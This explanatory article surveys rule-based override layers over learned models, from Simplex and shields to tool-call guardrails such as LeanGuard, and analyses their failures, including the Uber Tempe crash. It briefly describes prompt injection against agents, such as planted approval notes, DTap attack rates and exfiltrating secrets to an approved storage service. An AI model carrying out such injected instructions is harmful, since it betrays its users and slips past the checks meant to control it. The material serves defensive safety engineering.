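# How rule-based override layers with final authority over learned models fail

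## What an override layer is and what it promises

An override layer is a component that uses explicit rules to check each action proposed by a learned model, usually a neural network. It can block, correct or replace the action before it takes effect. The layer has final authority when neither the learned model nor anything downstream can reverse its decision. Engineers have put such layers, or similar components, into aircraft, robots, driverless cars and software agents built on language models.

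The arrangement has many names because several fields developed it separately. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call it run time assurance and list sandboxing, safety filtering, active safety and emergency braking among its aliases. They do not require the checked controller to be learned. Their running example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, overrides a human. In May 2016 it pulled a jet out of a dive after the student pilot had passed out in a turn of nearly 9g. It also lacks final authority, since the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off. Auto GCAS is therefore a well-documented relative of the layers that sit over learned models.

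### One cycle in a car

A car might have a learned planner that proposes a path many times a second and a rule-based layer that can override it by braking. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, uses the same calculation for a small ground rover. Braking prevents a collision only if it starts while the stopping distance is still shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

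Now the sensors report a stationary obstacle 26.5 metres ahead, and the planner proposes to hold speed for the next tenth of a second. The monitor, the part of the layer that decides whether a proposal is acceptable, calculates that this would leave the car 24.5 metres from the obstacle and needing 25 to stop, so it rejects the proposal. The fallback, which is whatever the system does in place of a rejected proposal, is full braking, and the car stops 1.5 metres short of the obstacle. If the obstacle had been 40 metres away, the layer would have sent the planner's command to the wheels unchanged. A layer that corrects proposals could 
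instead start by braking at about 2 metres per second squared, which at 26.5 metres is just enough to keep a stop possible for one more cycle, and brake harder in the next cycle if the planner still proposed to hold speed.

Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that obey a rule now from the smaller set of states in which the system can go on obeying it, and the monitor has to check for the second. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall. The monitor therefore needs a specification (the exact statement of what the layer must prevent or guarantee), a model of how the system moves, and a fallback to judge against. If the same car had weaker brakes, some proposals that were acceptable would become unacceptable.

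### The four main forms

The Simplex architecture switches control from an unverified controller to a trusted backup when safety is at risk. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, developed it for factories and defence systems and did not consider learned models. They describe a plant that never installed a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. They proposed routing all of a new software module's communications through a trusted "safety unit", which could therefore lock the module in a safe state. In a demonstration, they invited audience members to insert bugs into the program balancing an inverted pendulum, and the bugs did not degrade the control. Phan and colleagues later replaced the untrusted software with a neural network in simulations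 of a rover and an artificial pancreas. They note that in traditional Simplex the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over.

A safety filter changes a proposed action, usually as little as possible, so that it meets a safety condition. Hobbs and colleagues trace the main version to barrier functions, which researchers first developed to verify that a system stays within bounds. A barrier function assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that keeps the number from falling below zero. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that outsiders program over the internet, uses such a filter because its operators cannot verify every visitor's code. The filter adjusts the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions. Its adjustments are smooth, whereas a switch can flip back and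 forth, wearing out actuators and, in a car, jolting passengers.

A shield is an override layer that software computes from a formal specification and a model of the environment. Bloem and colleagues proposed it in 2015 for systems that react continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to earlier work on monitoring running programs and formally supervising feedback controllers.

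The algorithm that computes a shield treats safety as a game against the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains the method with a delivery drone on a grid. The algorithm first marks every crash state as dangerous. It then adds each state from which the environment (wind, or another aircraft) can force the drone into a dangerous state whatever the drone does, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The shield allows only actions that keep the drone in the remaining states. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions in advance or wait for the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In one demonstration, the drone had to avoid a second drone that was modelled as trying to hit it. The shielded learner never broke the safety rule, even in training, and learned the task in a fraction of the time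 the unshielded one took. The shield had a complete model of that grid world, though, and such models are rarely available outdoors.

Tool-call guardrails are override layers for language-model agents. These agents act by writing tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to run a command, send an email or move money. The guardrail checks each call and its arguments against a list of rules, then accepts or rejects it. The usual fallback is a refusal, which the agent receives as text and can respond to. This design draws more on access control in operating systems than on control theory, and it often has no model of what will happen after the call. Some products sold as guardrails use a second language model as the judge, so they are not rule-based in the sense used here.

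Some self-driving cars and language-model agents use such checks. Waymo has described an onboard validation layer that checks the trajectories its learned driver generates. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users write deny rules, and ordinary software checks a tool call against those rules before the call runs.

### Why engineers want the last word to be simple

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Lui Sha, who led the work on Simplex, gives an example from outside control engineering. Sha imagines a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast program finishes, the same component checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or a timer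 runs out, bubble sort sorts the list. The result is always correctly sorted, however bad the fast program is, and it is usually quick.

This approach depends on results being easier to check than to produce. A sorted list can be checked in one pass, but there is no general way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution lets the system execute a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller can still recover from the resulting state. He calls this "using simplicity to control complexity", which is also the title of his 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes the principle as a general technique for keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose elaborate main flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller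 uses control laws from the 747, which had by then been in use for over 25 years.

Override layers are even more attractive for learned models. In commercial aviation, potentially catastrophic failures should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and Hobbs and colleagues observe that neural controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. But the proof for the override layer does not get harder as the model grows, and engineers need not repeat it each time they retrain the model.

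A small override layer can still be hard for a person to check. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that shields are often about as hard for people to interpret as the learned systems they guard, because software synthesizes them automatically. A computer can verify such a shield against its specification, but a person reading it may not notice that the specification was wrong. The layer also adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker. Hobbs and colleagues advise leaving it out where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can test the main controller exhaustively.

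### The guarantee and its five premises

What the layer promises is a conditional. The system will not cause the harm in question, whatever the learned model proposes, if:

1. the rules capture the harm;
2. the situation lies within what the rules assume;
3. the inputs are true;
4. the intervention comes in time;
5. the fallback is safe.

An override layer is valuable because its guarantee holds whatever the learned model proposes, and for some designs this has been proved. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves it for a variant of Simplex in which both the main controller and the backup are unverified. The system always stores a plan that would keep it safe indefinitely. At each step the controllers offer a new plan, and the monitor accepts it only if it would also keep the system safe indefinitely. Otherwise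 the system carries out the next command of the old plan. Since the first plan is safe and only safe plans can replace it, the system is safe at every step. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, there was a collision when neural networks flew the aircraft without the layer, but with it the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart.

The proof is short because it assumes a correct list of acceptable states, an accurate model of how the aircraft move, a true reading of where they are, and a safe plan to start from.

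Each of the five premises can fail while the other four hold. For example, if the braking car's rule covers only obstacles ahead, the car can swerve into a cyclist alongside it while passing every check. More generally, Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield will not keep the system out of a harmful state if the model behind the shield wrongly treats that state as harmless.

A correct rule can still fail if the road is icy. If the tyres can slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 100 metres, and a monitor that still assumes 25 metres will approve proposals that make a crash certain. The car has left its operating domain, the conditions its engineers designed it for and argued it was safe in. Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from a model are invalid once the real system departs significantly from that model.

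False inputs also defeat the layer, and this failure is harder to notice. Koenighofer and colleagues say that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly. If the planner and the monitor read the same blocked camera, both go wrong at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Delay is also a problem. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robots, notes that the robot and its surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so a sound target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 10 metres during a half-second delay, but in the example it had only 1.5 metres to spare.

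The last premise is harder to meet than it looks for a car, because full braking is a poor choice in front of a lorry that is following too closely. Mehmood and colleagues suggest steering to the roadside before stopping. For a drone, they propose landing at the nearest emergency site. Fast fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so for these they propose flying in circles that do not intersect until a human can step in. Sometimes no safe action exists. Koenighofer and colleagues say that no shield can be computed in that case, and that the practical course is to lower the safety requirement if possible.

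The premises can fail separately, but one condition can also make several fail at once. Ice, for example, lengthens the stopping distance, makes an otherwise timely intervention late, and turns hard braking into a skid. Because the layer has final authority, no later check can catch a missed intervention, meaning a harmful proposal that the layer lets through.

Where absolute safety is out of reach, some shields are designed only to limit risk. The designer sets the limit, and the shield allows any action after which the chance of disaster within a fixed number of steps can still be kept under it. In an example from Koenighofer and colleagues, the limit is 10 per cent over four steps, and an agent meets it by taking the risky action at most once. However, the shield permits that action at every step, because a cautious continuation is always available afterwards, so an agent can keep taking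 it and exceed the limit.

### When the override does the damage

The five premises concern harm that the layer should prevent, and don't by themselves stop it from rejecting proposals that were fine. Mehmood and colleagues note that a monitor can trivially achieve safety alone by rejecting every new plan, and they prove a second theorem about when the main controller keeps control. That theorem requires, among other things, a monitor that accepts every safe plan.

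An override of an acceptable proposal is a false intervention, and the harm it does varies a great deal. In a second drone demonstration by Koenighofer and colleagues, where wind could push the drone off course, a shield that tolerated no risk made the drone take the longest route, and it earned a lower reward than it did under shields that allowed a risk of 3 or 5 per cent. A lift door that reopens when nobody is there wastes a few seconds. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there may cause a collision, and a guardrail that rejects the second half of a database migration can leave the data in a worse state than if the migration had finished or never started.

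The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false automatic recovery, or "fly-up", would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. With a faulty navigation unit, the system might even roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The requirements therefore forbid an automatic recovery whenever a supporting subsystem has failed, which leaves the pilot without that protection until the subsystem is working again.

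## Errors made when writing the rules

An override layer's guarantee holds only if its rules cover the harm it is meant to prevent. People usually start with a wish, for example that a shop's agent should never change an order without the customer's agreement. To turn the wish into a rule a computer can run, they pick something the layer can measure, such as a recorded confirmation, and list the exceptions. They then set any numerical values, decide which rule wins when two disagree, and write the result in a programming or policy language. A mistake at any of these steps becomes part of the specification, and the layer enforces it as strictly as it would a correct rule.

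### Stand-ins and missing exceptions

A rule can test only what the layer can measure, so its author often has to choose a stand-in for the harm. ClawsBench is a benchmark in which agents do office work in simulated workplace services. Its policy tells agents to stop and change strategy after more than three identical calls, because an agent that keeps repeating itself is probably stuck. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) turned this instruction into a check that counts identical requests. The check flagged an agent that wasn't stuck but kept rereading a list of labels while it created labels and tagged messages.

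A rule can lack a needed exception even when the condition it checks is a sensible stand-in for its purpose. One policy requires agents to read content before sharing it outside the company. A user named a file and asked the agent to share it with an outside colleague, which the agent did without opening the file. The check flagged the agent because the rule had no exception for files chosen by the user.

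Hua and colleagues designed these checks for a kind of insurance. A company that provides an agent deposits money and promises that the agent will follow certain rules. If the recorded tool calls show that the agent broke one, the customer receives a payout. The checks run after the tool calls and have no authority over the agent. But because they are explicit rules about tool calls, a guardrail could apply them before each call, and each false alarm would then be a false intervention.

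The checks raised false alarms in 22 of the 298 runs that contained no violation, or 7.4 per cent, and Hua and colleagues sorted all 22 by cause. In 15, the information the rule needed existed only in free text. For example, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and typed her address into the request. The check compared recipients with a list built from structured records, and her address was not on it. The other seven came from ambiguous policies. In one, a customer moved five airline bookings from business class to economy, which includes fewer free bags. The check treated the extra bags as chargeable, but the written policy does not cover bags already on a booking.

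These counts depend on who decides what counts as a violation. For two of the three benchmarks, including ClawsBench, three language models voted on each run. Two people then checked 30 of the ClawsBench runs and found five violations, only one of which the models had found. They judged one of the seven "ambiguous" alarms to be a real violation.

Gaps in the agents' records caused far more missed violations than false alarms. With the records that the agents' software normally keeps, the checks found a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. When Hua and colleagues changed the software to record more, including the customer's approval of the exact call, the figure rose to 79.8 per cent. In simulated customer service, it rose from under 20 per cent to about 60 per cent. False alarms across all the benchmarks went from 20 to 22. Rewording the rules could not have produced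 this improvement, because the original records lacked the facts that the rules needed to test. The researchers recommend designing an agent and its rules together.

Lists of forbidden words are a crude stand-in for the content a rule is meant to block. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon lifted the block. A few other names also stopped ChatGPT, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after it falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. OpenAI did not explain how the tool worked, but the abrupt stop suggests a text match outside the model. If the aim was to prevent false claims about one person, the block was too broad, because it also stopped true statements about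 that person and any mention of others with the same name.

### A wrong number in the following-distance rule

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that an override layer can use as its specification. One rule sets the distance that a car must keep from the car in front. The distance has to be long enough for the follower to stop in time if the leader suddenly brakes hard:

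d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

- d is the smallest safe distance between the cars, taken as zero if the formula gives a negative number.
- v is the follower's speed and u is the leader's.
- ρ (rho) is the follower's response time.
- a is the hardest the follower might accelerate during the response time.
- b is the weakest braking that the follower will apply after it.
- B is the hardest the leader might brake.

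The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond. During that time it might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and it then brakes at 4. The leader might brake at 8. The follower covers about 10.4 metres before braking and another 57.8 while braking. The leader stops in 25 metres, so the rule requires a gap of about 43 metres.

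If the follower can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, its braking distance is 92.5 metres and the gap should be about 78 metres. A layer set to assume 4 metres per second squared still allows a gap of 43 metres. If the leader then makes the emergency stop that the rule was written for, the follower can hit it at about 13 metres per second (47 km/h). Until then, every check passes and the log shows no distance violations.

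The right braking values are hard to know. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists things that can weaken a car's braking without warning, including brake wear, overheating, a splash from a puddle and shallow tyre tread. The braking of the car ahead is even harder to know, because its owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than the formula assumes.

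Setting every value to its worst case would make the rule useless. If B is infinite, the last term vanishes and the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, that increases the gap from 43 metres to 68. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same point with a race car. An automated car that had to be safe behind any vehicle in the world would always have to keep the distance needed behind the one with the strongest brakes. Koopman and colleagues calculated distances for two cars at 25 metres per second under different braking assumptions and got results from 1.4 metres to 727. They suggest dividing the operating domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own values and its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified its conditions.

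Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numerical values, because these values determine what drivers may assume about one another. That would make the values public and consistent, but they would not account for brake wear in a particular car.

The meaning of a symbol can change between documents. In the original definition, b is the braking that the follower promises to apply. Koopman and colleagues describe it as the least braking the car is capable of, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes it as the most that is comfortable. If b is a comfortable 4 m/s², a car that can brake at 7 m/s² has plenty in reserve, but if 4 m/s² is the car's limit, any wear makes the rule unsafe. The 2022 paper quotes example values that also include a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², and these reduce the required gap at 20 m/s to about 34 metres.

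Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula itself misses. The formula compares only where the two cars would stop, so it can miss a collision before then. If the follower has much better brakes than the leader, it can hit the leader while both are slowing down, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. With the speeds and response time of the example, but braking of 8 for the follower and 4 for the leader, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero, although the cars need about 2.4 metres. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the follower brakes less hard than the leader, but someone who copies only the formula may not notice that assumption. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula to cover this case.

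### Rules that conflict

Two reasonable rules can be impossible to obey together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine adding a rule that a car must speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. If the car in front brakes at the same moment, the car in the middle has to accelerate and brake at once. They avoided this in the single-lane case by writing each duty as an upper limit on acceleration. The layer calculates a limit for each surrounding car and applies the lowest, which satisfies all of them.

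Access rules usually resolve conflicts in favor of prohibitions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a tool-call guardrail that blocks an action if any rule denies it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, a default decides. This method always gives an answer because a guardrail can always refuse a call, whereas a car has no equally neutral option. But a broad prohibition can silently cancel a permission that someone meant as an exception to it, causing a false intervention.

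Software can find some conflicts between rules before deployment. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses the tools of Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, to flag rules that contradict each other or have no effect. The compiler in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports an error if one rule permits an action and another forbids it under the same condition. If the conditions differ, it only gives a warning, because the rules may be compatible, as with "students can register" and "students cannot register after registration closes". A person still has to decide which of two conflicting rules the organisation meant.

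### Translating prose into logic

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary language, and researchers increasingly use language models to translate them into executable policies. Habib and colleagues measured how often such translations preserve the meaning, using 714 policy sentences from public requirements documents for a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system. For each sentence, a language model filled in a fixed form recording who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under what condition. An ordinary program then compiled the forms into an executable policy. The researchers, with help from a language model, compared each result with its original sentence without knowing which translation system had produced it.

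Their system translated 95.7 per cent of the sentences faithfully and made errors on 31. The four methods they compared it with made between 69 and 115 errors. In 18 of the 31 errors, the sentence stated a permission or a duty, but the translation recorded only that one thing belonged to another. If a sentence says that a health worker is presented with a list of conflicting appointments, the translation might record only that the system contains the list, omitting the health worker's permission to see it. Seven errors gave a duty the wrong trigger, four dropped a condition, one named the wrong object, and one came from an empty sentence. An override layer using these rules would intervene wrongly where a permission was lost and miss necessary interventions where a permission's condition was dropped.

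The 95.7 per cent includes translations with minor problems, such as an overly general name or a missing detail. Only 77 per cent had no problems. In a layer with final authority, an overly general name may not be a minor problem, because it can give access to more data than the original sentence was meant to allow.

Conditions can also disappear after a correct translation. Habib and colleagues loaded their policies into the Policy Machine, an enforcement program that cannot check conditions, from the US standards institute NIST. In the first version, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7 per cent) always applied when they should have applied only under certain conditions. The Policy Machine answered all 390 test requests exactly as the loaded policy required, even where that policy gave too much access. The researchers recommend a stricter version that leaves out conditional permissions and lets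 the application check them. This version denied 23 of the requests that the first had granted.

Structural checks on a policy catch few errors of meaning. When researchers deliberately broadened permissions, for example from a patient's identifier to the whole record, these checks caught 11 of 120 cases. Habib and colleagues therefore turn each rule back into an English sentence and ask a language model whether the original sentence states it. Together with a few simple checks, this method sent 10.5 per cent of the sentences to a person for review and found 26 of the 31 errors. However, the same model translated the sentences into rules and, in a separate call, judged the results, so it may repeat some of the same errors when judging.

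Mondl and colleagues measured how much of a written policy they could translate into Cedar. They started from 88 safety rules for agents that handle medical records, 23 of which other researchers had already coded by hand. A language model drafted the translation, other models and Cedar's own tools reviewed it, and the researchers replayed recorded agent runs against the finished rules. On ordinary tasks with the benchmark's default tools, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

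Mondl and colleagues count these blocks as violations of their translated rules, which cover more of the policy than the hand-written ones. The paper measures coverage and does not report how many of the blocks were correct. The blocks may have been correct, because two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before changing anything. But the figure would be the same if the translated rules required evidence that the recorded runs could not contain. An agent in a replay also cannot ask for confirmation and try again. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch protection off entirely.

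### LeanGuard and the limits of proof

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) goes further than checking for contradictions. It presents a tool-call guardrail written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. When an agent proposes a call, the surrounding software takes a snapshot of the real database and checks a log of earlier events. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note saying the customer has approved a payment has no effect.

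LeanGuard allows a call only if a permit in the policy covers it, it meets every applicable requirement and no prohibition applies. Rules can refer to the past, for instance by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. If a fact that a rule needs is missing or malformed, LeanGuard refuses the call.

Sankar and colleagues defined what a policy means in two ways: as the program that makes the decisions, and as a separate definition in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. They proved that the two agree for every policy and every history of events, so any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy as written. Lean checks the proof once, when engineers build the policy, so individual calls do not need their own proofs.

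The test of LeanGuard used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms. Five Qwen language models each attempted 278 tasks in three conditions: without a guard, with a bare refusal when LeanGuard blocked a call, and with feedback that named the broken rule and gave a hint.

| Result on τ²-bench | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
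| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls that ran | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls blocked | none | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | none | 34 | 48 |

Bare refusals reduced task success by 3.8 percentage points, which was statistically significant. Refusals with feedback reduced it by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. The effect of adding feedback varied between models, from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5 points for the largest model. Most of that loss probably came from random variation between runs. The largest model solved 43 tasks only with bare refusals, and in 35 of them the run with feedback had no refusals, so the model received no feedback.

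The zeros in the table follow from the design, since the same policy decides which calls LeanGuard blocks and which count as forbidden. A more independent check used a language model to compare each episode with the benchmark's original prose policy. The model flagged 9.7 per cent of episodes without a guard, 5.6 per cent with bare refusals and 6.5 per cent with feedback. LeanGuard therefore seems to have reduced real violations too, though by much less than the zeros suggest.

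Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a corrected version of a refused call and prove that the policy allowed it. This worked for 88 of the 252 refusals that a change to the call's details could fix, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran on recorded refusals, so the agents never received these corrections.

A second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an agent malicious instructions. With feedback, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, and of attacks hidden in material that the agent reads from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent. Success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because the researchers had let the agents read data but not change it. About half of the harmless tasks lost were medical cases in which LeanGuard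 blocked the agent from registering the patient. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely involve changes, success on those tasks stayed at about 75 per cent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. Sankar and colleagues say a policy that allowed harmless changes would give less protection.

Other attacks need no tool call, such as getting the agent to misstate a bill or invent a company policy in its reply. Among the customer-service and travel attacks judged only on the agent's reply, 41.0 per cent succeeded without LeanGuard and 30.2 per cent with it.

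The proof cannot catch a wrong policy, because the program and the logical definition both take the policy as given. If whoever wrote the retail rules forgot to require that the customer owns the order, the program would let one customer cancel another's order, the logical definition would allow it too, and the proof would still be valid. Palumbo and colleagues state the same limit for FORGE, whose guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

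The τ²-bench policies consist of 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. A language model helped to draft them, and people corrected them by hand. They cover only the part of the prose policy that can be enforced by checking tool calls. Two of the rules were stricter than the prose and accounted for 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls, so nearly one block in ten stopped something that the original policy did not forbid.

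LeanGuard also allowed some calls that it should have blocked. The judging model flagged 88 episodes in which LeanGuard had run with feedback and had allowed every call that went through. The researchers' audit found that some of these flags were the judge's mistakes. For example, it wrongly flagged 18 roaming activations when the customer's line really was abroad. Other episodes broke rules that nobody had translated, such as a limit on total extra data and a requirement to collect all the items before an exchange. In a few, the record of the customer's consent was wrong. One recorded approval omitted the payment limit that the customer had set, and the proof could not detect this because it covers only what happens after the conversation has been turned into a record.

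## Rules in situations their authors did not foresee

A rule can work in every case its author considered and fail in one the author did not foresee. It sorts situations into categories fixed in advance, such as "vehicle" and "pedestrian", or "approved address" and "any other address". A new situation may resemble one of these categories closely enough to trigger the rule, perhaps wrongly. If it matches none of them, the layer takes its default action. Engineers call a system brittle if it works well on familiar cases and fails abruptly on unfamiliar ones.

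### Defaults for cases that no rule covers

Suppose a company writes rules for an agent that looks after customer accounts, and another team later gives the agent a tool for merging accounts. None of the rules mentions merging. If the guardrail allows actions that no rule mentions, the agent can merge any two accounts, including those of two strangers who share a name. If the guardrail blocks such actions, the agent can't merge any accounts, and a customer who opened two by accident has to wait until someone writes a new rule.

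If an override layer allows whatever its rules don't cover, it will miss some interventions, while a layer that denies by default will sometimes intervene when it shouldn't. Gaps in the rules are likely to be found sooner when the default is to deny, because a customer who cannot merge accounts will probably complain, while a wrong merger may go unnoticed for months.

Denying by default suits most tool calls because a refusal usually does little harm. LeanGuard denies by default, but in the DTap tests its read-only policy kept the agents from completing most of the harmless tasks they could otherwise complete.

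Denying by default also does not block a new case that an existing permit covers. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an agent that may upload files only to an approved storage service. An attacker who can steer the agent has it upload stolen secrets to a location the attacker controls on that service. The destination is on the approved list, so the default denial does not apply.

Even stopping a car can cause harm or disruption, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in 2023 and when Waymo cars stalled during a San Francisco power cut in 2025. The important default may also come well before braking, in what the software assumes about an object it cannot identify. Uber's test cars used a permissive default, which treated such an object as stationary. A restrictive default would treat it as able to move in any direction, but the car would then slow down for a lot of drifting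 rubbish.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

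The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label. For example, it generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

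| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
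| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, but the woman's sideways movement could be detected only by comparing her positions over time. Without that history, the system defaulted to predicting that she would stay where she was. When a wrong label lasted long enough to build up some history, the system used the goal assigned to that label and predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it.

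The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB lists this among the reasons for the wrong predictions, but it was probably not the decisive one. The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and if it had done so consistently, it might have predicted from her speed and direction that she would cross.

These prediction rules gave the planner wrong predictions but did not control the brakes. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to pass the woman on the right. At 1.2 seconds, it detected that this would no longer work and that a collision was imminent. From then on, a separate set of rules determined how the car could brake.

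Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

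After the delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Removing just one of these two rules would not have helped much. Without the delay, the system would still have classified the crash as unavoidable and chosen the gradual slowdown, although the alert would have come a second earlier. If Uber had allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash but kept the delay, hard braking could have begun only in the last fifth of a second before impact. Braking could also build up no faster than 5 metres per second cubed, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and the system detected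 the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The braking rules had final authority over the automated system, but the operator could still brake or steer at any time. Unlike a typical override layer, the rules held back an emergency response instead of supplying one. The NTSB describes both the rules and the prediction logic as fixed features of the design. Its account does not establish how much of the system's object labelling was learned.

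The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators.

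Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks but had not turned this experience into a prediction rule. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained the operators for these encounters with motorised dummies. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### The braking system that Uber had switched off

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It was closer to a conventional override layer than anything in Uber's software, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

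Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The simulated car warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before it. It avoided her in 17 of the variations, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

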